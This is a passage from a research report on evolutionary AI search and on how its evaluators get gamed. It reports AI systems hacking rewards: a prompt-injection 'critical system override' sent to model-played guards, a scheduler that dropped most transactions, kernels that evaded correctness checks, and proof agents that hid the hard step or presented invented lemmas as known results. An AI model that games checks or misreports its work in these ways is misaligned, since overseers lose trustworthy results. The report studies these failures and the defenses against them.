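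Within minutes, AlphaEvolve found a strategy that would win $110 every time if the guards followed their rules. It scored only $83 because the cheap models playing the guards could not reliably answer questions such as what they would say if asked something else. Later candidates reworded the questions and reached $94. AlphaEvolve then proposed prompt injection, inserting text that overrides a model's instructions. The final program told the guards that a "critical system override" required them to answer truthfully, and it scored the full $110. The exploit could outscore the correct strategy because the evaluator had undervalued that strategy.

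Fixing one flaw in an evaluator can create another. In a second experiment, programs had to identify a hidden function by questioning a cheap model that had access to it. The best programs phrased their questions so that the model revealed the formula. Georgiev and colleagues then restricted the model to answering "yes" or "no". That worked better, but the model often answered incorrectly, so the search had to work with noisy information.

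### A scheduler that skipped its work

One of the tasks that Oved and colleagues used was to put database transactions in an order that finishes them quickly. The score was

1,000,000 / (1 + completion time)

and each program had to schedule three workloads of 100 transactions. The evaluator checked that a schedule was a valid ordering of the transactions it contained, but not that it contained all of them. The best program from AdaEvolve scheduled one transaction per workload and left out the other 99. Its completion time was 46 and its score 21,277. The best program from EvoX, which scheduled everything, took 227 and scored 4,386.

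Only 2 of AdaEvolve's 40 runs produced this exploit. A study with one run would have had a 5% chance of including it, and a study with three runs about 15%. The exploit also distorted the comparison of single runs, in which AdaEvolve came first with an average of 4,766. If both exploiting runs scored about 21,277, the other 38 averaged about 3,900, and that average would have put AdaEvolve last.

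OpenEvolve's best program is arguably more worrying. It left out about 45 transactions from one workload and completed the other two. Its score of 4,973 is a believable 13% above EvoX's, whereas a score more than four times any earlier result invites suspicion. Oved and colleagues kept both programs in their results to allow comparison with earlier work, which used the same evaluator, so some of those earlier results may also come from incomplete schedules.

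### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an evolutionary system that writes kernels (programs for Nvidia's graphics processors). The company claimed that these kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary code in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), outsiders could not confirm these speedups. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, reports that a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and pointed out a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let some of them avoid the correctness test. Such kernels can be extremely fast because they don't have to compute the right result.

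Sakana AI admitted the exploit and later published a stricter evaluator, robust-kbench. The follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), shows that the problem also affected KernelBench, a public benchmark, where some kernels passed the checks with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times.

### More exploits from a stronger model

Some versions of Vesper used a second agent to review each candidate's code after scoring and exclude any it judged to be exploits from becoming parents. It flagged 7.8% of the candidates from GPT-5.2-Codex, or 16.6% when the agents could consult a database of past attempts. It flagged none from the less capable GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models exploit evaluators more often.

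Each rate is an average over two runs, and the reviewer was itself GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. Ishibashi and colleagues report no human check of its verdicts, so the true rates could be higher or lower, and a model may fail to detect the kinds of exploit it produces itself. But the runs without a reviewer support the same conclusion, since GPT-5.2-Codex produced the impossible scores above 10 billion, while the smaller model's highest scores were all possible.

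Results from two models on one problem are weak evidence for a general trend. But NIST, the US standards agency, says models may have had chances to learn these strategies in training, which is a reason to expect such a trend.

### Selection on noise

A search can also pick the wrong candidate when scores vary by chance, even if the evaluator has no flaw to exploit. Gideoni and colleagues found this when they used three search methods to design agents that answer competition math questions through a fixed series of language-model calls. The searches scored every design on about 100 questions from the 2024 competition, counting repeats. The chosen designs scored more than 10 percentage points lower on the 2025 questions, while a hand-written design that used majority voting scored only about 5 points lower.

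The 2025 questions were probably harder, which would explain why every design lost points. Luck in the selection can explain the rest. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that it would take more than 60 attempts at each question to reduce the typical random error (the standard deviation) to 0.5 points. This error shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts, so with the usual three it is about 2.2 points. The luckiest of 50 equally good designs would score about 5 points too high, which is roughly the size of the extra loss. The chosen designs also did worse when the researchers re-evaluated them on the 2024 questions, and the difficulty of the 2025 questions cannot explain that drop.

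Re-evaluating a program can show that its score was lucky, but it may not reveal that the program exploits the evaluator. In the scheduling task, each evaluation used a random workload, so Oved and colleagues re-evaluated the best program from each run. The program that skipped 99 transactions still came first, because skipping them improves the score on any workload.

Adding candidates can also affect the two failures in opposite ways. Suppose the true quality of candidates follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and each score includes a random error of the same size. On average, half of the winner's scoring lead over a typical candidate is luck, however many candidates there are. Now suppose a flaw also gives 1 candidate in 1,000 an extra 10 points, regardless of its quality. The table shows how much better than average the winner really is.

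| Candidates | Random error only | Random error and a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1.1 |

The larger search still finds a better candidate when there is only random error, but with the flaw it almost certainly picks an exploit that is worse than the smaller search's candidate. These figures assume independent candidates, and evolution could make the problem worse by producing variations on the exploit.

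### Remedies and their costs

The best protection is an exact evaluator that the candidate cannot influence, but exact checks can be slow. For the uncertainty inequality, Georgiev and colleagues tried a fast evaluator that used rounded numbers and let some errors through, and a slower one that used exact fractions. Rigor can also mean reporting a less impressive result. They estimate that their object for turning two corners in a corridor has a volume of 1.84, but they can guarantee only 1.81.

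One compromise is to use a fast check during the search and a stricter one at the end. On a problem about polynomials, Georgiev and colleagues measured each candidate at a limited number of points and later rechecked the results at more points. With this approach, the search may use all its compute on candidates that fail the final check.

Some checks take almost no work, such as counting the transactions in a schedule or rejecting a packing that scores above 2.88, but it is hard to think of them before an exploit shows they are needed. Simple limits also miss exploits that stay within them, such as an invalid packing that scores 2.7.

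Hidden tests catch candidates that do well only on the examples used in the search. They leave fewer examples for the search, and they stop being hidden once someone uses their results to choose between candidates. They also fail if they share the evaluator's flaw. The incomplete schedules would have scored just as well on hidden workloads, because the evaluator still would not have counted the transactions.

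The direct remedy for noise is to evaluate every candidate more times. For the agent designs, reducing the random error to half a point would cost more than 20 times as much as the usual evaluation, which typically costs $1 to $10 per design. Gideoni and colleagues instead recommend testing every design briefly and re-evaluating only the best 20%. They estimate that this costs half as much as giving every design the longer test. With this procedure and a more robust way of comparing designs, independent sampling found a design that performed about as well as taking the most common of ten answers.

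Staged evaluation works less well against exploits, because exploits can fill the places in the second stage. In the example with 10,000 candidates, about ten benefit from the flaw. A stricter test of the top ten would probably reject nearly all of them and never evaluate the best candidate that doesn't benefit from it.

A second agent can catch exploits that nobody anticipated, but its reviews use up tokens. In the Vesper tests, every version had the same total budget:

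| Model | Database of past attempts | Best valid score with review | Best valid score without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |

With GPT-5.2-Codex, the versions with review produced about a quarter fewer candidates. Ishibashi and colleagues write that review improved this model's results, but the scores don't show an improvement once impossible scores are excluded. With only two runs per version, they don't show that review does harm either. Review should help more where exploits get believable scores, since a simple limit was enough to remove the impossible ones here.

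Reviewing only the winning candidates takes less work. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) does this for Sakana AI's archive of about 30,000 kernels. For each of 59 problems, the review starts with the fastest kernel that had passed as correct. If that kernel exploits the benchmark or only calls PyTorch's own functions, it is rejected and the next fastest is reviewed. This makes the comparison fairer, but it can't recover the effort the original search spent on exploits.

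People can also review candidates, and they may notice things an automatic reviewer misses. Their time is the main constraint, so they can usually inspect only a few. Inspection is easier when the result is a short function or a construction they can check separately. The programs from AlphaEvolve's search mode are hard to interpret, but a person can verify the packing or set of points a program produces without understanding how the program found it.

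### When the evaluator is only an approximation

One line of code can fix a missing check on a schedule, but no such fix works for an evaluator that measures a proxy, something easier to measure than the result researchers care about. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* describes how an agent can improve its score on such a proxy without improving the real result, or even while making it worse.

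Kernels are a fairly mild case. Because of rounding, an evaluator has to accept outputs that differ slightly from the reference. *The FM Agent* (2025) tightened KernelBench's tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 to better reflect real use, and increased the number of timed runs from 10 to 128. A tighter tolerance rules out some careless shortcuts, but it may also reject kernels whose errors would be harmless in practice. The right tolerance depends on how the kernel will be used, which the benchmark does not measure.

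It can be unclear what counts as exploiting an evaluator. Suppose an agent design does well on competition questions because it suits their style. That is a success if the goal is to win competitions, but not if the goal is to make agents better at mathematics. A reviewer cannot tell which goal applies from the evaluator alone, so someone first has to state what the score is meant to measure.

More precise measurement doesn't help either. Testing a design on 10,000 competition questions would nearly eliminate luck, but it would still only measure performance on competition questions. It helps to test some candidates on the real goal during the search and correct the evaluator when its scores disagree with the results. But each of these tests uses as many resources as the proxy was meant to save, and if there are too few of them, most of the search can go toward improving the wrong thing.

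## Research problems without a cheap automatic evaluator

In much of research, no program can score an attempt, either because nobody knows how to write one or because a single score would take a week in a laboratory or a month on thousands of processors. Researchers then use a substitute, such as a proof checker, a simulator or a language model as a judge. How far evolutionary search can spread beyond packing and scheduling depends on how good these substitutes are.

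### Four requirements

A search can rely on an evaluator that meets four requirements:

1. It runs without people.
2. It is cheap enough for thousands of trials.
3. Its score tracks the real goal.
4. It gives partial credit, so that a candidate closer to a solution scores higher.

Packing circles into a square meets all of these conditions. Finding a factor of a very large number meets all except partial credit. A program can check a proposed factor in a fraction of a second without error, but a guess that is off by one scores no better than any other wrong guess.

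Evaluation time alone can rule out a search. Suppose a search needs to evaluate 5,000 candidates and can run 20 evaluations at once. If each evaluation takes 100 seconds, they take about seven hours in total. If each takes a week, they take 250 weeks, or nearly five years.

More equipment shortens the search only up to a point, because each generation has to wait for the results of the one before. If each test takes a week, a search with 100 generations of 50 candidates takes at least 100 weeks, however large the laboratory. Testing all 5,000 candidates at once would take only a week, but then no candidate could build on the results of another.

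Needing fewer candidates would help more. The agents in the AgenticEvolve study submitted only 90 per run, which a laboratory with 20 places could test in five weeks. But those agents could be selective because they ran their own experiments first, and in a slow field, preliminary experiments are slow too.

People are also slow evaluators. If an expert needs two days to judge a candidate, judging 5,000 would take that expert 10,000 working days, or about 40 years.

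### Verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed more generally that the ease of training an AI to solve a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He calls this "verifier's law" and predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify.

Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable: everyone agrees which solutions are good, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result correlates closely with quality, and the score is continuous. These largely match the four requirements. Fast and parallel checks limit the resources that evaluation uses, agreement and close correlation keep the score tied to the goal, and a continuous score gives partial credit. Wei does not separately list the remaining requirement, that checks run without people, but people could hardly check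 thousands of solutions in seconds.

The law is about training, but a search needs partial credit more than training does. Wei notes that most benchmarks only mark answers right or wrong, and that averaging these marks over many questions gives a continuous score. This works for a developer training a model on thousands of problems, but not for someone searching for a proof of one conjecture, who has only one result to average.

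The broad idea fits the evidence so far. Wei's example from AlphaEvolve, finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 unit hexagons, has all five properties, and so do most of the problems on which evolutionary search has set records. The claim that AI will solve everything solvable and easy to verify is harder to test, since a problem that stays unsolved may turn out to be impossible. It also looks too strong for problems without partial credit. Factoring large numbers is possible and the answer is trivial to check, but that doesn't make the factors easier to find. Wei's more cautious prediction, that AI will solve the solvable problems with all five properties within a few years, avoids this objection.

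The results on Erdős problems and OpenAI's manuscripts show a different limit of the rule. Models found those proofs by reasoning, with no score along the way, so AI can still solve some problems that don't meet the requirements for evolutionary search.

Wei also points out that people can make a task easier to verify by doing some work in advance, such as writing an answer key or a set of tests. Most substitutes for a missing evaluator are attempts to do this for research.

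### What each kind of problem lacks

In mathematics, the largest group of problems without a suitable automatic evaluator is those that require proving a general statement. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) estimates that the vast majority of open problems call for such a proof rather than an object that a program can check. A program can test a general statement on examples, but this is a poor measure of progress towards a proof, because a single failure refutes the statement and even a billion successes don't prove it. A proof checker such as Lean can verify a proof, but it accepts or rejects the whole proof and gives no partial credit.

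Laboratory and clinical work usually needs people and always takes time. Robots can do some of the handling in a laboratory, but they can't make a disease progress faster. Wei gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes seconds to propose but years to test on a general population. A quicker measurement, such as weight after a month, would allow more trials but might not predict long-term health.

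In AI research, some results appear only when a developer trains a model at full size. A program can measure these results accurately, but the training is too expensive to repeat throughout a long search. *Discovered, Not Designed* (2026) describes an evolutionary system that designs neural networks and their training methods. When every candidate requires training a full language model, a fixed budget covers only a few rounds of proposal and evaluation. A complete run of five searches on such models takes thousands of GPU hours.

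No automatic score measures how well a theory explains something. A program can measure how well a theory predicts data, and this works when the theory is a short equation, as in the tests where AgenticEvolve recovered 11 of 12 equations. But a table that stores the data also predicts it perfectly and explains nothing. Penalizing length rules out the table, but it doesn't show whether a short formula describes the real mechanism or only happens to fit over the range of the data. For FunSearch's record cap set, the evaluator returned only the size, and people supplied the explanation.

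Choosing which question to study meets none of the requirements. A question's value depends on what its answer leads to, which may take years to emerge, and even then experts often disagree about how valuable the question was. In all the searches described so far, a person chose the question before the search began.

### Two research questions that agents could not answer

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research questions without an automatic score in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. The questions came from two then-unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent received each question, and the paper's authors graded what it wrote. One question was about the personas that language models take on and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when the character of the data given to a model that works on tables has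 changed.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model calls, and rented GPUs. The authors rejected both results, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' problems did not come from the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to fix only one bug in their software. Nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled the ones that the researchers behind the papers had started with.

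The agents interpreted their evidence poorly. They started with their most ambitious hypothesis, tested it on a small or artificial dataset, and dropped it when the result was weak. In the personas project, the agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model and, when none worked, concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

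The agents used these small experiments as an improvised evaluator, which probably rejected good ideas. An evolutionary search can make up for such mistakes with more tries, but a researcher with only three serious hypotheses cannot.

Both agents also left more than half of their budget for model calls unspent, much like the single agent in the AgentGA study. Starting new agents helped in that study, but here a program would have had no score for deciding which of the new agents' papers to keep.

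Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the results and had answered the questions in a different way themselves. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in different agent software and saw nearly all the same failures. Newer models may do better. But successful engineering combined with poor judgment is what one would expect if agents are strongest where they get clear feedback. An agent can learn from a crash that its code is wrong, but it gets no comparable signal when an experiment is too small.

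### Machine-checked proofs

Lean is the best substitute so far for a mathematician who checks proofs. It runs automatically, needs little computation for most proofs, and almost never accepts a wrong one, but it gives no partial credit. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, tried to add partial credit so that they could use Lean in an evolutionary search.

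AlphaProof Nexus stores a population of unfinished proofs. Lean lets a writer fill any gap with the word "sorry", so a draft can compile with steps missing. Agents based on Gemini 3.1 Pro revise these drafts using Lean's error messages, and can call AlphaProof to fill particular gaps. A cheaper model compares drafts for plausibility, clarity and novelty. The system converts these comparisons into Elo ratings, as used in chess, and uses the ratings to choose which drafts to develop.

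The system solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each, not counting the cost of failed attempts. If each of the 353 attempts cost $300, the total would be about $106,000, or about $12,000 per solution.

The ratings were a poor guide on at least some of the problems that remained unsolved. Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the highest-rated drafts for a random sample of these problems. The agents had often moved the whole difficulty into one gap, a lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, despite being told not to. Other drafts relied on lemmas that the agents had made up but described as known results. Counting gaps would have the same weakness as the ratings, because a draft with one gap of this kind may be no closer to a proof than a draft with ten small ones.

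Tsoukalas and colleagues then gave the nine solved problems to a basic version without evolution, ratings or AlphaProof. Each of its agents repeatedly revised its own draft, kept notes on what it had learned, and never saw the others' work. The basic version also solved all nine. The full version cost between a half and a fifth as much as the basic one on two of the harder problems, and about twice as much on most of the others.

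This test favored the full version because it left out any problem that only the basic version could have solved. Every version with evolution also used the ratings, so the test cannot separate the effects of evolution and the ratings. The choice of model mattered more than either. The basic version solved none of the nine problems with two smaller Gemini models, and AlphaProof by itself also solved none.

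A later comparison is even less favorable to the elaborate search. Tsoukalas and colleagues had also used their system to prove 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Adamczewski gave the same conjectures to single agents that had little more than a command line, a text editor and Lean, with a limit of $50 each.

| System | Conjectures resolved | Average cost of each success |
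|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof Nexus | 44 (9%) | About $10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, simple agent | 22% | $9 |
| GPT-5.5, simple agent | 26% | $6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, simple agent | 147 (30%) | $10 |

Adamczewski takes this as a sign that it may be better to give a model simple tools and let it decide how to use them. The comparison can't establish that, because the simple agents used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which came out two and three months after the model in AlphaProof Nexus. The counts are also hard to compare, because people had checked that the Lean versions of the 44 conjectures matched the originals, but nobody had checked the 147. A badly translated conjecture is often easier to prove, though translation errors would have to be very common to explain a difference of more than three to one.

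In Adamczewski's own tests on a random subset of 100 conjectures, more elaborate agents did not raise the success rate either, whether he added subagents and a permanent memory or a large library of mathematics papers. Spending more did raise it, by roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase. With a limit of $200, Claude Fable 5 resolved 44% of the subset.

Wang and colleagues left formal proofs out of HorizonMath partly because they consider them expensive to check at scale. For elementary statements like those in the OEIS, the cost now looks modest. With Claude Opus 4.8, each resolved conjecture cost about $130, counting every failed attempt at its full $50. But such statements involve mostly whole numbers and simple operations, and Lean can express a problem only if someone has defined the objects in it. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that their successes came mostly in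 areas such as combinatorics and number theory, where Lean's library is well developed and problems often break into manageable parts.

A second model can also translate a finished proof from ordinary mathematical language into Lean. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports a system that did this for all seven target theorems in two papers on Erdős problems, producing about 27,000 lines. The commercial system Aristotle failed on both papers after tens of hours. With this kind of translation, a model can reason in any form and still have its proof checked at the end. It doesn't provide partial credit, because there is nothing to translate until a proof exists.

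Even a perfect proof checker can accept a proof that answers the wrong question. For two Erdős problems, AlphaProof Nexus first proved statements about "density", which turned out to be the wrong notion. After people corrected the statements to lower density in one and upper density in the other, it solved both again. For a problem from the mathematician Ben Green's list, it proved a version about real-valued functions. Green explained that he had meant complex-valued functions, and the researchers had to find a candidate counterexample numerically and formalize the new question before the system could solve it.

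### Simulators

A simulator replaces a slow or expensive experiment with a computation. The SIGOPS article *Let the Barbarians In* divides computer systems research into five stages: formulating the problem, setting up a way to evaluate solutions, designing a solution, evaluating it, and writing the paper. Researchers typically spend weeks or months alternating between design and evaluation, the two stages that language-model search automates. A person provides the evaluation setup, which may be a simulator.

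A search can exploit a simulator's errors, just as it can exploit any other flaw in an evaluator. For example, if a simulated network never loses a message, the search may find a program that works only when no messages are lost.

How serious this is depends on how well people understand what they simulate. Engineers designed computer networks and processors, so they know most of the rules a simulator has to follow. In much of biology, researchers are still trying to discover the rules. A cell simulator can test whether a drug should work according to current knowledge, but it can't reveal an effect that current knowledge leaves out.

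### Small tests in place of large ones

Researchers who don't have the compute for a full training run on each candidate can use a proxy, such as training a smaller model, using less data or stopping early. Baskaran, Hebbar and colleagues write in *Adaptive Proxy Evaluation for Autonomously Improving ML Agents* that a weak proxy promotes candidates that look good early and fail later, while a strong one takes too much compute to use on every candidate. For example, a change that makes a model learn faster at first may score well in a short run but leave the model worse at the end of a full one.

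They describe another problem with agents that design their own tests. If each candidate comes with its own measurement, the results can't be compared. Their solution is a separate evaluation program that scores all candidates and adapts as the search proceeds.

*Discovered, Not Designed* builds the small tests into the search. It uses small parts of the full training data as separate search problems that take less compute. Candidates that do well on these go on to intermediate tests, and the best of them go on to full training. The accompanying benchmark measures success by quality on the full task. This is the right test of a proxy, because a good score on a small part of the data is worth little by itself.

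Even a rough proxy can be very useful if researchers use it only to decide which candidates to test fully. Suppose full tests are exact, candidates are independent, and their quality follows a bell curve. If the correlation between the proxy and the real result is 0.5, a candidate that scores two standard deviations above average on the proxy is typically one standard deviation above average on the real result. The table shows the chosen candidate's average quality, in standard deviations above the mean.

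| Method | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Full tests of 20 random candidates | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Proxy tests of 5,000 candidates | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Proxy tests of 5,000 candidates, then full tests of the best 20 | 2.7 | 3.1 |

A proxy with a correlation of 0.3 is worse by itself than 20 full tests, even when it is applied to 250 times as many candidates. Combining it with 20 full tests works much better than either method alone. In the example of the laboratory with 20 places, those tests would take one week, while fully testing every candidate would take nearly five years.

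The calculation is optimistic for evolutionary search because the candidates are not independent. Each generation starts from the candidates that the proxy scored highest, including some whose scores are too high, so the correlation could fall during the search. This is a reason to run some of the full tests before the search ends.

A proxy can also be a model trained on past experiments to predict the results of new ones. Running it takes very little compute, but it is likely to be least reliable on candidates unlike any in its training data, which a search for new ideas tends to produce.

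### Language models as judges

Where no measurement exists, a language model can compare two candidates and pick the better one. In *Duel-Evolve*, Karlekar, Zheng and colleagues (2026) base an evolutionary search on such comparisons, using the same model to propose and judge candidates. They argue that comparisons are often easier to obtain than scores, which for many tasks are unavailable, unreliable or too sparse. Such a judge meets three of the requirements, since it runs without people, costs little, and can rank unfinished work. Making its preferences track the real goal is harder, as shown by the hopeless drafts that were rated highly in AlphaProof Nexus.

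Kirgis and colleagues required their agents to send drafts of research papers to three outside AI reviewing tools and to a separate reviewing agent, which saw only the paper and a conference review form. The reviewing agent never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, for instance that the agent that wrote the paper had picked the personality traits in its study by hand.

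Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models may be better at judging research than at doing it. If so, model judges could guide a search or provide a training signal. But both papers the models reviewed were bad, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that a reviewer that rejects everything would have the same record. Testing whether the models can tell good research from bad would require giving them good papers as well.

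The AI reviews also did little to guide the work. They listed the few objections that human experts regarded as fatal among many minor ones. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. In one project, all ten rounds of revision ended in a "weak reject", so the verdict did not distinguish better drafts from worse ones. One of the outside tools was much more lenient than the others and recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents cited its opinion in their final reports, and a search that could choose among judges would presumably select the lenient one too.

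Human judgment is a noisy standard for a model judge to imitate. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round of review.

Models can judge both answers and questions. Gemini chose the OEIS conjectures from a collection of 2,649, with instructions to pick interesting ones that were not famous. It is hard to assess how well it chose. Adamczewski found that a single prolific mathematician had proposed 37% of them and that 47% concern sequences whose entries list no references, and he thinks most have received little attention. They may still be good questions, but solving them is little evidence that the model can recognize an important one. Programs can also pose questions. AlphaProof Nexus proved a conjecture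 about graphs that Graffiti, an automated conjecturing program, made in 1996.

Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, combines model judges with real experiments. Its agents propose scientific hypotheses, compare them in a tournament with Elo ratings, and revise the better ones. Laboratories then tested a few of its proposals. Some existing drugs it suggested for acute myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer, inhibited cancer cells in culture.

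The follow-up makes these results much more convincing than a high rating would. But it is weaker evidence that the tournament works, because experts helped choose which drugs to test. A fair test would also have included proposals that the judges ranked low. Cells in a dish are a proxy too, since many drugs that work there fail in patients. The system's main practical use may be to narrow a long list before expensive tests. In the table above, even a judge with a correlation of 0.3 would be useful for this.

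### Turning a research goal into a score

Sometimes researchers can choose a goal that existing tests already measure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, is an example from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Public benchmarks exist for many alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). Agents proposed training methods and data to improve a model's scores on several of these benchmarks at once while largely preserving its general abilities.

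The best methods significantly reduced the ten kinds of failure they targeted. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Starting the agents from human ideas did not improve their results. On deception, the best method outperformed the ideas of experienced researchers.

This approach meets the four requirements better than most substitutes. A benchmark averages over many test questions, so it gives partial credit even if each answer is only good or bad. Using several benchmarks makes it harder for a method to succeed by exploiting a flaw in one of them. The tests on new benchmarks and larger models directly check whether the score tracks the goal.

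However, people had already done some of the hardest research by noticing that models flatter their users, deciding that this was a problem, describing it precisely and writing questions that reveal it. This is why Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to "well-characterized" failures. A failure that nobody has described has no benchmark, and a search that improves scores on all the existing benchmarks could leave it untouched or make it worse. The held-out tests can't rule this out, since they measure failures that people already know about.

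The alignment study and the study with the two NeurIPS questions both gave agents open-ended work in AI research. The agents did well when their results were scored and badly when they had to judge the results themselves. The models and tasks also differed, so the score may not be the only reason. A direct test would give the same agents the same alignment problem with and without access to the benchmarks.

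### Problem classes and their substitutes

The table below lists the best available substitute for each class of problem. Most substitutes still need people at the start, at the end, or both.

| Problem class | Missing requirement | Best stand-in | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs of general statements | Partial credit | Machine-checked proof, with model ratings for unfinished drafts | The formal statement may not match the intended one, and ratings can favor drafts that hide the hard step |
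| Laboratory and clinical work | Running without people; low cost | Simulators or model judges to select candidates, then real experiments on a few | Simulators repeat their errors, and a success in cells may not carry over to patients |
| Training results that appear only at large scale | Low cost | Smaller or shorter training runs, then full runs for the best candidates | Candidates that look good early may fail later |
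| Explanation and theory | Tracking the real goal | Model judges, or prediction scores where the theory is an equation | Nobody has shown that the judges recognize good work, and accurate predictions may explain nothing |
| Choosing which question to study | All four | Model selection from a list of questions, or goals that existing benchmarks measure | The importance of the selected questions is uncertain, and benchmarks cover only problems that people have already described |

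## Deployed use and the share of research it can cover

Outside mathematics, AlphaEvolve has mostly succeeded where a company already measured what it wanted to improve, such as the speed of a program or the length of a route. These results are useful, but they don't by themselves support the claim that problems with good evaluators make up enough of research to automate it. Whether that claim is true depends on how much time researchers spend on such problems.

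### Savings at Google

Google uses a system called Borg to assign jobs to the machines in its data centers. AlphaEvolve found a simple rule that helps Borg do this more efficiently. When Novikov and colleagues announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025, the rule had been running for over a year, and they reported that it recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. The rule is short, readable code, which made it easier to debug and deploy.

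AlphaEvolve also made a matrix multiplication kernel used in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Running the kernel 1.23 times as fast saves 19% of its time. For that saving to equal 1% of the total training time, the kernel must have taken up only about 5% of it. No speedup of this kernel could therefore have cut training time by more than about 5%.

In chip design, AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit that engineers had already heavily optimized. The new circuit had to pass tests showing that it still computed the same results before Google included it in an upcoming TPU, its own AI processor.

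Novikov and colleagues reviewed a further year of use in May 2026. By then, Google was using AlphaEvolve regularly in TPU design. Other results included:

- rules for deciding what to keep in a cache (fast temporary storage), which took two days to find instead of months of intensive human effort
- 20% less unnecessary writing to storage in Spanner, Google's database
- 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants, after changes to a model that corrects DNA sequencing
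- a model for planning electricity flows that finds a workable solution in over 88% of cases, up from 14%

All these figures come from Google, and neither announcement gives the running costs or the number of problems on which AlphaEvolve failed. The 0.7% saving is still fairly convincing, because Google had a strong reason to measure it correctly and kept using the rule. The claims about time saved are harder to assess, because they compare the time a search took with an estimate of the time people would have needed.

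### Results from customers

Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a private preview of AlphaEvolve for Google Cloud customers in December, and Google made it generally available on 9 July 2026. Customers supply the starting program and the evaluator, and they run the evaluator themselves.

*Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) quotes reports from early customers. The payments company Klarna tried nearly 6,000 candidates in three weeks, about one every five minutes, and doubled the speed of one of its largest training pipelines. The retailer Coolblue improved its demand forecasts by over 5% in 200 iterations. FM Logistic shortened its warehouse routes by 10.4%, saving over 15,000 kilometers of staff travel.

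This is advertising, so it leaves out customers who gained nothing. It also favors the best figures. The advertising company WPP reported gains of 5% to 10% across several uses, but DeepMind's review gives the figure as 10%. Researchers at Old Dominion University write that AlphaEvolve rediscovered a mortality model from the 1990s "with no prior knowledge of that literature", though Gemini may well have seen that literature in training.

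The customers' accounts also indicate what people still do. At the software company JetBrains, "engineers still own the benchmark, review, and release decision".

### Computer systems research

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tested search on published and unpublished problems from their own field, the design of networks, databases and other large computer systems. *Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes 11 tasks, most of which the researchers gave to OpenEvolve. The table shows seven of the 11.

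| Task | Result | Time | Cost (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running jobs on discounted cloud machines, one region | Savings 7% higher than with the best published policy | 5 hours | $20 |
| The same in several regions | 26% cheaper than a hand-tuned policy | 1 hour | $5 |
| Assigning AI models to processors | 18.5% cheaper than the published solution | 40 minutes | $5 |
| Repairing faulty network measurements | Repair score 9% better than the published solution | 8 hours | $10 |
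| Reordering tables for language-model queries | About as good as the published method, 3.9 times as fast | 1 hour | $7 |
| Sending data between clouds | Same cost as the published solution | 1 hour | $5 |
| Compressing a model's weights | Similar size, but the model predicts text 14.2% worse | 12 hours | $20 |

In the first task, a cloud company rents out spare machines at 60% to 90% off but can take them back at any time. A job running on these machines has a deadline, and each switch to a new machine requires setup time. When a job falls behind, the published policy takes any discounted machine, even one the company will soon take back, so repeated setups can use up the job's time. The evolved policy tracks how long recent machines lasted and waits if they were unreliable and there is time to spare.

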